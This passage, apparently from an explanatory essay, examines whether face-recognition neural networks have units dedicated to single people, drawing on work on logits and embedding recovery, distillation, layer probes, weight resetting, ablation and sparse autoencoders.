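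Shea observes that a written word plausibly gets its meaning from the thoughts of the people who use it, but that mental representations can't all get theirs this way, since the explanation would never end. An identity unit looks rather like a written word, because it relies on a reader outside the network to connect it with a name. Developers keep a list that matches each unit to a name, and without it nobody could tell from the answer "unit 4,127" that the network had picked Ann. The unit would still respond to the same face, though, so its connection with the face doesn't depend on the outside reader.

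How much the lack of an internal user matters depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that together are enough for a state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman deliberately leaves "system" vague enough to include any organized physical entity.

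If printing the right name counts as the network's behaviour, Ann's unit and the pattern across h both appear to meet all four conditions. They would then represent Ann at successive stages, and "readout" would describe how the unit gets its information without denying that it represents her. If the system ends at the logits, there is no naming behaviour to explain and the unit fails the conditions. Including the printed name seems more natural for a network built to name people, but it is open to William Ramsey's complaint, cited by Yetman, that machine-learning researchers count practically any causal step between input and output as a representation, which makes the term explain little. The conditions are meant to prevent that, and a unit that only adds up its inputs at the last step is a borderline case for them.

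### Getting the embedding back from the logits

A single logit contains less information than the embedding, because one number can't determine 512 others. But the full list of logits may contain as much information as the embedding, which is a problem for the view that the whole identity layer is only a readout.

In the toy network, each logit is the sum of two embedding numbers, and one can solve the three equations for h:

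h₁ = (z_Ann + z_Bea − z_Cal) / 2

h₂ = (z_Ann + z_Cal − z_Bea) / 2

h₃ = (z_Bea + z_Cal − z_Ann) / 2

Ann's photograph produced logits of 2, 1 and 1. Putting them into the formulas gives h = (1, 1, 0), the embedding the lower layers computed.

For a network of any size, the general formula is

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ (z − b)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The formula works if W has full column rank, which means that every possible change to the embedding changes at least one logit. This requires at least as many identity units as embedding numbers. The network of Deng and colleagues easily has enough, with 85,000 people and 512 numbers, although a large count doesn't by itself guarantee full rank. Because their design fixes the length of every embedding before computing the logits, one would recover the direction of the original embedding but not its length. And if some change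 to h barely affects any logit, small rounding errors in the logits could spoil the recovery in practice.

When the recovery works, the data processing inequality becomes an equality, I(z; Y) = I(h; Y), and the identity layer keeps all the information in h in a different form. Each logit measures how strongly the photograph shows the features that distinguish one person. Together, the logits describe a face by its resemblance to everyone in the training set, so the identity layer as a whole is a distributed code.

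When Ann turned her head, her own unit's logit of 1.7 was not enough to show what had changed. But the formulas recover the embedding h = (0.8, 0.9, 0.3) from all three logits, 1.7, 1.1 and 1.2. Whatever information h contained about the turn of her head is therefore still in the identity layer, spread over the three units.

So "localist" and "readout" both describe a single identity unit better than they describe the whole layer. Ann's unit shows only how strongly the photograph suggests Ann, but a person can recover everything the embedding contained by looking at all the units. Here too, though, decodable information may go unused. A plain classifier that prints only the top name does not use the pattern among the other scores.

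### What the scores of the wrong answers can teach

Another network can use that pattern. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks on the outputs of large ones. They point out that a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but far less likely to be mistaken for a carrot. The difference shows which things the large network treats as similar.

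Ordinary training labels, or hard targets, identify only the right answer. Hinton and colleagues trained the small network on soft targets, which are the large network's probabilities for all the answers. To raise the probabilities of wrong answers, which are often close to zero, they divided every logit by a temperature T before applying the softmax.

With logits of 20, 10 and 5 and T = 1, the two wrong answers get probabilities of about 0.00005 and 0.0000003, which hardly affect training. With T = 10, the three probabilities are about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, and the small network can learn from the difference between the wrong answers.

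The large network made 67 errors on a test set of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples, so it could learn what a 3 looks like only from how strongly the large network had taken other digits for 3s. The small network got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set wrong, mostly because the constant added to its score for "3" was far too low. After they raised that constant, it got only 14 wrong. They chose the increase that gave the best overall result on the test set, so the figure of 14 is somewhat optimistic, but changing one constant could not have given the network information about the shape of a 3.

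In this experiment, the small network could not have recovered the full embedding from the large network's logits, because the large network had 1,200 units in its last hidden layer and only ten outputs. The logits still conveyed enough about how digits resemble one another for the small network to recognize a digit it had never seen. An output unit's weak responses to the wrong classes are therefore not just noise, but carry information about resemblance.

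Some of these low scores may still be noise. Hinton and colleagues caution that training puts almost no constraint on logits far below the average. When their small network had only 30 units in each hidden layer, moderate temperatures of 2.5 to 4 worked best. They take this as a strong hint that ignoring the very low logits can help. By analogy, if an identity unit gives a face a score of −8 rather than −9, the difference might reflect an accident of training more than any likeness.

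*What is Left After Distillation?* (2024) still treats the probabilities that a large model assigns to incorrect classes as evidence of how it generalizes. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) notes that if the large model is too accurate and too confident, its soft targets begin to look like hard ones and the benefit disappears. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) recommends using the logits instead of the probabilities to preserve the information about incorrect classes.

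The face network of Deng and colleagues would be an extreme case. Suppose a typical photograph of Ann, which scores about 62 on her own unit, has an embedding 70 degrees from Bea's weight vector and 90 degrees from Cal's. Bea's unit then scores about 22 and Cal's scores 0. The softmax makes both probabilities extremely small, but the logits show that the photograph looks more like Bea than like Cal.

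### What picking the highest score adds

To name the person, the network or the program around it has to compare the logits and return only the name with the highest one. This step is separate from the identity units and the softmax. Ann's unit computes its logit without any input from Bea's, and the softmax converts the logits into shares but still gives every identity a share.

Choosing the name with the highest logit discards nearly all the information that made the embedding recoverable. The toy network outputs "Ann" for logits of 2, 1 and 1, for the 1.7, 1.1 and 1.2 of her turned head, and for a close decision of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.3. The name alone doesn't distinguish these cases. A choice among 85,000 names conveys at most about 16.4 bits, whereas an embedding of 512 numbers could convey 512 bits even if each number had only two possible values. Hinton and colleagues' hard targets have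 the same limitation, since they identify one answer and omit how similar the others were.

This loss also makes the answer useful. A person can act on "Ann" but can't do much with 85,000 scores, and anything that has to treat Ann and Bea differently must at some point choose between them. Choosing a name also makes a plain mistake possible. For the odd photograph of Bea, the scores of 1.7, 1.5 and 1.2 may be a fair description of a face that looks like both women, but the name "Ann" is false. If a representation of Ann must be able to be wrong about her, the chosen name meets that condition more clearly than her unit's score does.

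## Where in the layers a person's identity is worked out

If Ann's unit is only a readout, the layers below it must already separate her photographs from everyone else's. It is hard to tell which layers do this, because removing any one of them gives nearly the same result. Some of the best evidence comes from VGG-Face, a network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. According to *Prediction error processing and sharpening of expected information across the face-processing hierarchy*, it was trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people.

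### How simple detectors add up to a face

A filter in the first layer of VGG-Face covers 3 by 3 pixels, so it can detect little more than an edge or a spot of colour. Later layers combine outputs from neighbouring positions, first into contours, then into parts such as an eyelid or a nostril, and then into arrangements such as wide-set eyes above a short nose. The filters stay at 3 by 3, but pooling shrinks the maps they work on, so filters in later layers cover more of the face. In the last convolutional layer, Conv5_3, each unit depends on a patch 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide.

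Layers of weighted sums alone could not do this, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose a and b are the brightness of two pixels on either side of the ridge of Ann's nose. Light from the left gives a = 1 and b = 0, and light from the right gives a = 0 and b = 1. Flat skin gives 0 and 0 in shadow or 1 and 1 in the light. For any weighted sum, the scores of the two nose pictures add up to the same total as the scores of the two skin pictures, so the nose pictures can't both score higher than both skin pictures.

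Two units with rectifiers solve the problem. One computes max(0, a − b), the other max(0, b − a), and a unit in the next layer adds the results. The sum is 1 for the nose under either light and 0 for flat skin. A rectifier can also make a unit respond only when two features are present. If an eye detector and a nose detector each output 1, then max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) is 1, but if either feature is missing, the result is 0. Pooling adds tolerance to position by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring outputs. If an eyebrow detector outputs 0, 0 and 5 at three neighbouring positions, and then 0, 5 and 0 after the face moves slightly, the pooled value is 5 both times.

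By repeating these steps, a network can form combinations of features that differ between people but change little across photographs of one person, even if each feature varies with viewpoint. *View-tuned and view-invariant face encoding in IT cortex* modelled face neurons in monkeys as combinations of local orientations and colours. Each combination was sensitive to the view, but together they separated the faces of one person from those of others.

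### The order in which trained networks develop these features

*A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* describes a model designed to detect bars and edges first, then face parts, then views of a face, and finally identities. Networks trained only to identify people seem to develop a similar order on their own. Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties*, trained a seven-layer network on faces and tested it with pictures of 25 people, each from eight directions. In layers 3 to 5, pictures taken from the same direction produced similar patterns of activity, regardless of who was in them. In layer 7, just below the identity layer, the patterns were similar for pictures of the same person. The match between frontal and full-profile pictures remained weak, probably because the training set had few profiles.

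In networks that identify people by their bodies, the features also express viewpoint less strongly near the end. *AttriBE* (2026) measured how strongly the features in one network express the direction a person is facing. The measure rose to about 0.75 in the middle layers and dropped to about 0.4 in the last one.

The arrangement of facial parts also gains importance from the input to the top layer. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024) edited photographs of 48 women, either by moving the eyes or mouth or by replacing them with another woman's. They measured how much each edit changed the image in raw pixels and in the embeddings of two face networks. Replacing a part had about the same effect in pixels and embeddings, but moving a part had a much larger effect in the embeddings, so the layers in between must amplify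 differences in spacing. The study compares only the two ends of the network, so it doesn't show which layers are responsible.

*Emergent Region-Level Facial Correspondence in Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer to locating such a change, though in a general-purpose vision model. At block 18, the code for one person's nose resembled the code for another person's nose more than it resembled the code for a mouth. On average, matching regions were 4.93 times as similar as non-matching ones. By block 24, the ratio had fallen to 1.48 because the model had blended the regions into a description of the whole face.

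### Why removing a layer doesn't settle the question

In a plain network such as VGG-Face, each layer receives input only from the layer before it. If an experimenter sets a whole layer to zero, every later layer receives the same input for every photograph, so the network gives the same answer for all of them. This happens whichever layer is zeroed, so the test shows that every layer is necessary but can't be used to rank them.

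Residual networks, which include many modern face networks, are an exception. Each block adds something to its input, turning x into x + r(x), so x still passes through if r(x) is removed. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) cites earlier work in which deleting some blocks did little harm to accuracy. But a block the network can do without may still contribute, if other blocks do similar work and can make up for its loss.

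Researchers therefore use finer measures.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer, without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Their probes compute weighted sums followed by a softmax, as an identity layer does, so training a probe on a given layer tests whether an identity layer would work there.

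Alain and Bengio placed probes throughout ResNet-50, a residual network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. The probes' error was 99% at the input, 94% after the first block, 77% after the eighth, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It fell at almost every step, and no single block lowered it by more than 10 percentage points. If face networks behave the same way, there may be no single layer where identity is worked out.

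Some of this smooth decline may come from the method. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each map to a single number, which discards the positions of features. This left three numbers for the raw picture, 256 for the first block and 2,048 for the last. The early probes therefore had far fewer inputs, which partly explains their high error rates.

A probe's success also doesn't show that training put the information there. In a small network for handwritten digits, passing the pictures through untrained, random layers cut the probe error from 8% to 2%. A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information, either. Nikita Marshalkin (2026), in *Position: Age Estimation Models Do Not Process Biometric Data*, tested networks that estimate age, including one made by his employer. He first compared features from his employer's network directly, with the threshold set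 so that 1% of pairs of different people passed as the same person. This comparison missed 27% of true matches on an easy test. After he trained a new face-recognition layer on the same frozen features, the system missed only 2%, but even then it missed 67% on pairs of photographs taken 30 years apart. Marshalkin points out that adding the layer creates a new face-recognition system, and that its results don't show what the age estimator computes.

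In networks that do use the information, the training loss still acts directly only on the last layer, so Alain and Bengio regard any separation of the categories in earlier layers as a by-product. A middle layer can be essential for recognizing Ann even if a probe can't yet identify her from its output. The rectified nose units, for example, don't identify anyone, but later layers can build on their output.

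### Putting a layer back to its starting weights

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a network depends on what one layer has learned. After training, they reset a single layer's weights to their initial random values and left the other layers unchanged. In a second version, they gave the layer new random values. They did not retrain the network in either case.

In a small, fully connected network for handwritten digits, resetting the first layer to its starting values destroyed performance, but resetting any one of the later layers did almost no harm. Networks built on the VGG design, which VGG-Face also uses, showed a similar pattern on small pictures of objects, with the lower layers more sensitive to resetting than the upper ones. Residual networks had sensitive layers at several depths. In ResNet-50, resetting one block raised the error on a 1,000-category task from 34.7% to 38.5%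 on average.

In the digit network, the final layer was among the layers that could be reset to their initial weights with little loss of accuracy. It has one unit per digit and corresponds to an identity layer. Giving any layer new random weights, however, reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The lower layers had probably learned to map pictures of a 3 to the direction in which the "3" unit's weights initially pointed. New random weights point in a different direction, so they no longer match what the lower layers produce.

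This is a problem for the localist argument from memory, in which the knowledge specific to Ann is in the weights of her unit. If those weights could be reset to their initial values and the network still recognized her, what it learned about Ann would have to be in the layers below. But this network had only ten categories. A face network has to fit tens of thousands of people into an embedding of perhaps 512 numbers, and random initial weights might work much less well there. Zhang and colleagues tested no face networks, and they found that harder tasks made more layers sensitive to resetting.

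Even in the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, a layer can tolerate having its weights reset and still contribute to the output. A layer with random weights still transforms its input and passes the result on. When they reset all the layers that had tolerated it individually, the network generally failed, so it needed some of what those layers had learned.

### Dividing the output among the units

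A third measure is each hidden unit's share of a single answer, traced back through the network. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit's contribution as the combination of its response to the picture and its effect on the output. In the toy network, each embedding unit contributes its activation times its weight, so the three units contribute 1, 1 and 0 to Ann's logit of 2.

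In deeper layers, a unit's effect depends on the activity of other units, so Melander and colleagues average the slope of the output over ten steps between a baseline and the actual activity. The contributions in any layer then add up to the same output score, so the method can't rank layers.

Contributions can distinguish the units in a layer that matter for an answer from those that are merely active. A beard detector might respond strongly to a photograph of Bea's brother and lower Ann's score, but its activation alone would not show that effect on the score. In ResNet-50, contributions were concentrated in fewer units than activations were, and this concentration increased with depth. Melander and colleagues also grouped units that tend to contribute together. Removing such a group was much more effective at blocking one category in the seventh block they studied than in the sixth, well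 before the final layer. Their tests covered object categories and models of the retina but not faces, so it is still unknown whether a face network has similar groups for individual people.

### Fifty celebrities in VGG-Face

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, looked for identity coding in every layer of VGG-Face, using ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. As a check, they replaced the final layer with a 50-unit layer and trained only that layer. The network then identified the celebrities with 94.2% accuracy. They used the original network for the rest of the study. Its training set had included 23 of the 50 celebrities, but they obtained similar results when they excluded those 23 from the analysis.

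A unit counted as identity-selective if its responses differed significantly between the 50 people at the 1% level. A unit encoded a person if its response to that person was more than two standard deviations above its average response to everybody. A unit that encoded one person was a single-identity unit, and a unit that encoded several was a multiple-identity unit.

This requirement is much weaker than Bowers's, under which a unit's weakest response to its own person must exceed its strongest response to anyone else. If a unit's responses to different people followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of people, or roughly one in 50, would lie above the two-standard-deviation line. A unit with no special relation to anybody could therefore easily count as a single-identity unit. Among the 2,622 people in the training set, the same unit would encode about 60 by this requirement.

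Every layer had identity-selective units. In early layers, they probably responded to simple differences such as contrast, wrinkles or bright make-up. Later layers had a larger share of multiple-identity units, and each of these units encoded more people. Many of them responded to people who look alike, so their growth is compatible with the network getting closer to identifying one person. In the two layers below the identity layer, 24.9% and 36.5% of multiple-identity units encoded people who lay close together on Wang and colleagues' map of the layer's activity. Such a unit covered about 5 to 6% of the map. The identity layer of the original network could behave similarly, since most of its units belong to people outside the 50 and each may respond to several celebrities who resemble that unit's person.

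Wang and colleagues tested how well each layer separated the 50 people by training a new classifier on that layer's activations, using four-fifths of the photographs for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy rose through the network and then levelled off, with similar results in the last five stages: Conv5_3, the pooling step after it and the three fully connected layers, the last of which is the identity layer. The researchers concluded that Conv5_3 might already contain enough information to tell the people apart.

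This result puts identity three layers below the identity units, which supports the readout view, but less strongly than it appears to. The classifier could draw curved boundaries between people, whereas an identity unit takes a weighted sum and can draw only flat ones. Identity units attached directly to Conv5_3 might therefore do badly, and the next two layers may partly serve to straighten the boundaries. Separating 50 people is also far easier than separating 2,622, so accuracy could level off at this layer even if a full-sized test would show further improvement in later layers.

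Tests on pictures unlike the training photographs suggest that the later layers also help work out identity. With exaggerated caricatures, a classifier could no longer identify people from the early layers but still could from later ones. Accuracy on upside-down faces was similar to accuracy on upright faces in the early and middle layers but dropped in the later ones. The later layers seem to have specialized in faces as they appeared in training.

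### What damage to VGG-Face did

Wang and colleagues also damaged the network by setting units to zero after each convolutional layer. Removing a random 10% of units had little effect. With 30 to 50% removed, early layers still separated people about as well as before, but later layers became considerably less accurate. With 70 to 90% removed, the network could no longer distinguish people. Since every layer lost the same share of units, later layers were affected by their own losses and those of all earlier layers.

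Damaging one layer at a time avoids this build-up. Removing 30% of the units in a single layer had a limited effect on later layers, except when it was the first layer. This fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that VGG networks depend most on their lowest layers. Neither result means that the first layer recognizes anyone, since all the later layers depend on the edges it detects.

In another test, Wang and colleagues removed only the units they had found to be selective. Removing all single-identity units did about as much damage as removing a random 10% of all units. Removing all multiple-identity units did even less damage, and removing both kinds did about as much as removing a random 30%. They take this as evidence that the two kinds can compensate for each other and that the selective units are critical to recognition. The second conclusion needs a comparison with removing the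 same number of units at random. If single-identity units made up about 10% of the network, this result would mean that losing them was no worse than losing a random 10%.

Shuffling the weights was more destructive. Wang and colleagues rearranged the nine weights within each 3-by-3 filter, or mixed the weights of all the filters in a layer. Both methods kept the same weights but broke up the patterns training produced. Accuracy fell as the shuffling increased, and mixing whole layers eventually eliminated it.

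All these accuracies come from new classifiers, which can learn to use whatever information remains in a damaged layer. The network's own identity units can't do this, because their weights are fixed for the intact network's embedding. A lesion that leaves Ann's photographs distinguishable from Bea's could still shift both women's embeddings so far that Ann's unit no longer gives the highest score for Ann's photographs.

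## What single units encode and whether selective units do the work

An identity unit gets all its input from the embedding. If some embedding units already stood for single people, they would be better candidates for grandmother units than the identity units above them. Parde and colleagues examined the 512 embedding units of their face network one by one and in groups. Every unit carried information about who was in a photograph, but no unit identified a particular person.

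### How few embedding units are enough

They ran about 22,000 photographs of 3,531 people through the network and compared the resulting embeddings. They then repeated the comparison using only random samples of the units, with 50 samples at each size from 256 units down to 2. Their measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that two photographs of one person have more similar embeddings than two photographs of different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

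The area under the ROC curve was close to 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with 4 and 0.72 with 2, and it hardly mattered which units were in the sample. An area of 0.95 is good for comparing two photographs but much too low for naming someone. It means that a mismatched pair looks more alike than a matching pair 5% of the time, so a photograph of Ann would on average resemble about 180 of the other 3,530 people more than it resembles another photograph of Ann.

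The units supply different clues rather than being near copies of one another, which might explain why small samples work this well. Parde and colleagues found that the activations of different units were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.17 in absolute value for 95% of pairs.

They also split the variation in each unit's activation into differences between people and differences between photographs of the same person. Differences between people made up 69% on average and at least 66% for every unit. The average is somewhat inflated because there were only about six photographs per person, so even a unit that had nothing to do with identity would have about 16% of its variation between people. Correcting for this lowers the average to about 63%, which is still a lot for a single unit.

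On average, gender explained only 0.45% of a single unit's variation, and viewpoint only 0.2%. Yet a simple classifier using all 512 units got gender right 91.1% of the time, and a weighted sum of the units estimated viewpoint to within about 7 degrees. With only 32 units, the viewpoint estimates were no better than chance.

### Directions in the embedding

An embedding of just two units can show how information may be easy to read from a group of units but hard to read from any one of them. Let a be a facial feature with a value of 3 for Ann and 1 for Bea, and let v be 0.5 when the head turns left and −0.5 when it turns right. Suppose the first unit's activation is a + v and the second's is a − v.

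| Photograph | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, turned left | 3.5 | 2.5 | 6 | 1 |
| Ann, turned right | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | −1 |
| Bea, turned left | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Bea, turned right | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 |

Both units mix identity with viewpoint, here the turn of the head. Their sum depends only on identity, and their difference depends only on viewpoint. A weighted combination of units, such as this sum or difference, is called a direction in the embedding.

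Parde and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main directions in the real embedding. The first is the direction along which the embeddings vary most, and each later one has the most remaining variation at right angles to those before it. Information about identity was mostly in the first 150 directions, gender in roughly the next 50, and viewpoint in those after 200. Each of the 512 units was related about equally to all the directions, rather than to any one of these groups, so Parde and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in directions and that the units only serve as axes.

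A short calculation explains why training would produce this. Suppose one rotates every embedding h and every weight vector w in the same way, and call the rotation R. Then

(R w) · (R h) = w · h

so every logit stays the same, and so does the loss. Training therefore has no reason to prefer an embedding in which one unit measures one meaningful thing. (This holds only if the embedding does not pass through a rectifier. In the network of Taigman and colleagues it does, and since a rectifier acts on each unit separately, the choice of axes makes a difference there.)

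The argument applies only to the embedding. In the identity layer, the loss compares Ann's logit with the label "Ann", so a rotation that mixed her logit with Bea's would change the loss. Training therefore favors meaningful single units in that layer, and Parde and colleagues' conclusion about the embedding is no reason to expect the same result in the identity layer.

Their result also shows that recording from one unit at a time can mislead. The first unit in the table responds at 3.5 and 2.5 to Ann and at 1.5 and 0.5 to Bea, and its low responses to Bea are as informative as its high responses to Ann. A researcher who saw only this unit would probably report that it is tuned to Ann and tolerates changes of view, since 80% of its variation comes from identity. Parde and colleagues expect that a neurophysiologist recording from their network would likewise call most of the units "identity-tuned"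 and would find none tuned to gender or viewpoint, although the embedding carries both. They prefer to call the units identity separators. The journal version, *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021), makes the point that a readout gets different information from a single unit than from a population.

### Directions that sparse autoencoders find

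Principal component analysis can find at most 512 directions in an embedding of 512 numbers, and they must all be at right angles to each other. Faces probably differ in more than 512 ways. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that can find thousands of directions, on the assumption that only a few apply to any one face.

Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026), in *SCOUT*, trained such autoencoders on about 17 million embeddings from each of four face-recognition networks. The autoencoder turns an embedding x into 8,192 feature activations and sets all but the strongest to zero, leaving about 32 per face. Each feature n has its own direction d_n, a list of 512 numbers. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the embedding by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation z_n:

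x̂ ≈ Σ_n z_n d_n

Training reduces the difference between x̂ and x. Because only a few features may be active at once, a feature is more useful for this if it applies fully to some faces and not at all to others, as a beard or a pair of glasses does.

To learn what a feature means, Todorov and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a description. For baldness, they collected the 1,024 photographs that best fitted phrases such as "bald person" and the 1,024 that fitted worst, then looked for features that were active in many of the first group and few of the second. They kept a feature only if, according to CLIP's scores, at least 80% of the 10,000 photographs that activated it most also showed the same attribute. They found features for baldness, eyeglasses, smiling and East Asian appearance, among others. An earlier software library, FaceMINT (2025), also applies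 sparse autoencoders to face embeddings, but Todorov and colleagues describe its interpretation of features as largely manual.

One can edit a face by adding a feature's direction to its embedding:

x′ = (x + α d_n) / ‖x + α d_n‖

Here d_n has length 1, α sets the strength of the edit, and the division restores the embedding to length 1. For the baldness feature with α = 0.4, faces rebuilt from the edited embeddings scored 0.28 to 0.53 higher for baldness, depending on the network.

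The edits had very little effect on identity matching. Todorov and colleagues set a threshold at which 1% of pairs of different people pass as the same person. They then edited one photograph in each pair at the much greater strength of α = 1, trying every feature in turn. Before the edits, the four networks wrongly rejected between 0.20% and 0.33% of matching pairs. Afterwards they wrongly rejected a little over 0.4% on average. The largest increase from a single feature was 0.50 percentage points, from 0.23% to 0.73%.

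Geometry accounts for much of this robustness. If the added direction is perpendicular to both embeddings in a pair, an edit of strength 1 multiplies the cosine between them by about 0.71. A matching pair with a cosine of 0.6 would drop to 0.42, which can still be well above the scores of most pairs of strangers. The test was also fairly easy, because the threshold was lenient and error rates started below 1%.

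The embedding may still have features for single people. Todorov and colleagues searched for features that can be described in words, and they removed repeats of the same person from each feature's top photographs, so they would have missed a feature for Ann alone. Their autoencoders also rebuilt the embeddings roughly, with an average cosine of 0.77 to 0.83 between original and copy, or an angle of about 34 to 40 degrees. A copy that far off may lose much of what separates one person from another. FaceMINT's much larger autoencoders, with 65,536 features, rebuilt embeddings almost perfectly. Adding a feature shows how it can change a face, but not whether recognition depends on it. Deleting the feature would test that.

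It is also unclear how far the features depend on the method. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared single units with learned features in language models and scored both for stability, meaning how well the features and their combinations can be told apart. Learned features generally scored higher than units, which agrees with Parde and colleagues. But autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features scored only about 40 to 54 out of 100, against more than 98 for a design with learned thresholds. SCOUT's design is related to the lower-scoring type, although it switches to a threshold after training. The study included no face networks.

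### Does removing selective units do more harm?

Units in other networks can be much more selective than Parde and colleagues' embedding units, and it seems natural to expect that the most selective ones do most of the work. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. They measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

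where μ_max is a unit's average activation for its favourite category and μ_rest is its average for all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that responds to one category only.

They set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the loss on new pictures rose. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the loss less. In a 50-layer network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

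Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that memorized their training data relied more on a few units. Networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures withstood ablation better than the five that did worst.

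The index is poorly suited to identifying grandmother units because it can give the same score to a unit that responds most to one person and a unit that responds equally to two. In the three-person toy example, Ann's identity unit has an activation of 2 for Ann and 1 for the others, so its index is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or 0.33. The first embedding unit responds equally to Ann and Bea, with an activation of 1 for Ann and an average of 0.5 for the others, so its index is also 0.33. Bowers's measure, the weakest response to Ann minus the strongest response to anyone else, is 1 for the identity unit and 0 for the embedding unit. Lado (2025) notes that measures of selectivity in neuroscience range from simple ratios to detailed statistics, and that comparing them systematically has been difficult.

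### Overall accuracy and accuracy for one person

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found a second reason for the weak correlations. They studied AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy for youth hostels by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points.

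The two results are compatible because a loss of 23 points in one category out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. Choosing the largest of 365 losses will always pick up some chance variation, but the damaged categories in Zhou and colleagues' examples were the ones we would expect, such as waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. A unit's selectivity predicted its largest single-category loss well, but not the loss in overall accuracy.

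The toy network shows the same thing more clearly. Removing Ann's identity unit, as in Lettvin's story, lowers overall accuracy as much as removing the first embedding unit. If the network guesses between tied answers, its chances of naming each person correctly are as follows.

| Unit removed | Ann | Bea | Cal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ann's identity unit | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
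| First embedding unit | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |

Without the first embedding number, Ann's photograph matches Cal as well as it matches Ann, and Bea's matches Cal as well as it matches Bea. Cal's own photograph is still identified correctly because that number was already zero for Cal. Removing a shared feature thus partly impairs recognition of several people, while removing an identity unit eliminates recognition of one person, although average accuracy is the same in both cases.

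In a network of realistic size, average accuracy would barely change with the loss of an identity unit. Parde and colleagues' network was trained on 58,020 people. If there were equally many photographs of each person, deleting Ann's unit would stop the network from ever recognizing her, but could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.002 percentage points. By that measure, her unit would rank among the least important in the network.

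Hidden units rarely have such a clean effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most categories, some for particular ones and some for none. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) cites earlier work in which removing a selective unit harmed its category but helped others, leaving overall performance unchanged. The paper itself found that removing selective units did more damage early in training than later.

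*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), part of David Bau's doctoral work, provides the clearest link between what a unit detects and what the network loses when that unit is removed. The study used network dissection, which matches hidden units with ordinary concepts. The method marks the regions of a picture where a unit's activation is in its top 1%, and a separate program marks the regions that show a concept such as snow. If the two sets of regions overlap well across many pictures, the unit counts as a snow detector. In a network for scenes, removing the snow unit lowered accuracy for ski resorts by 9 to 10%, according to Feucht and Bau (2024) in *Neuron Interpretation*. The unit represents snow rather than ski resorts, but the network needs it to recognize some ski resorts. This evidence fits a network in which recognizing a category depends on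 several detectors for its parts, and a face network could well recognize Ann in the same way.

### Copies, groups and recovery

Removing one unit can also fail to show its importance if other units carry the same information. Suppose the toy's first embedding unit had an exact copy, and each of the two had half the original weight. The logits would not change. With one copy removed, Ann's photograph gives Ann's unit 1.5, Bea's unit 0.5 and Cal's unit 1, so the network still names Ann. It also still names Bea and Cal from their photographs. Someone who tested each copy separately would conclude that neither mattered, but removing both brings back the ties.

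Ablating groups of units avoids this problem. Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy for a given category. Removing five units lowered accuracy for that category by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. Some difference was certain because the researchers chose the units whose removal did the most damage, but its size suggests that recognizing a place depends heavily on about a dozen units in the layer. Wang and colleagues removed identity-selective units from VGG-Face but didn't compare the effect with removing the same number of random units, so their experiment can't show the same for faces.

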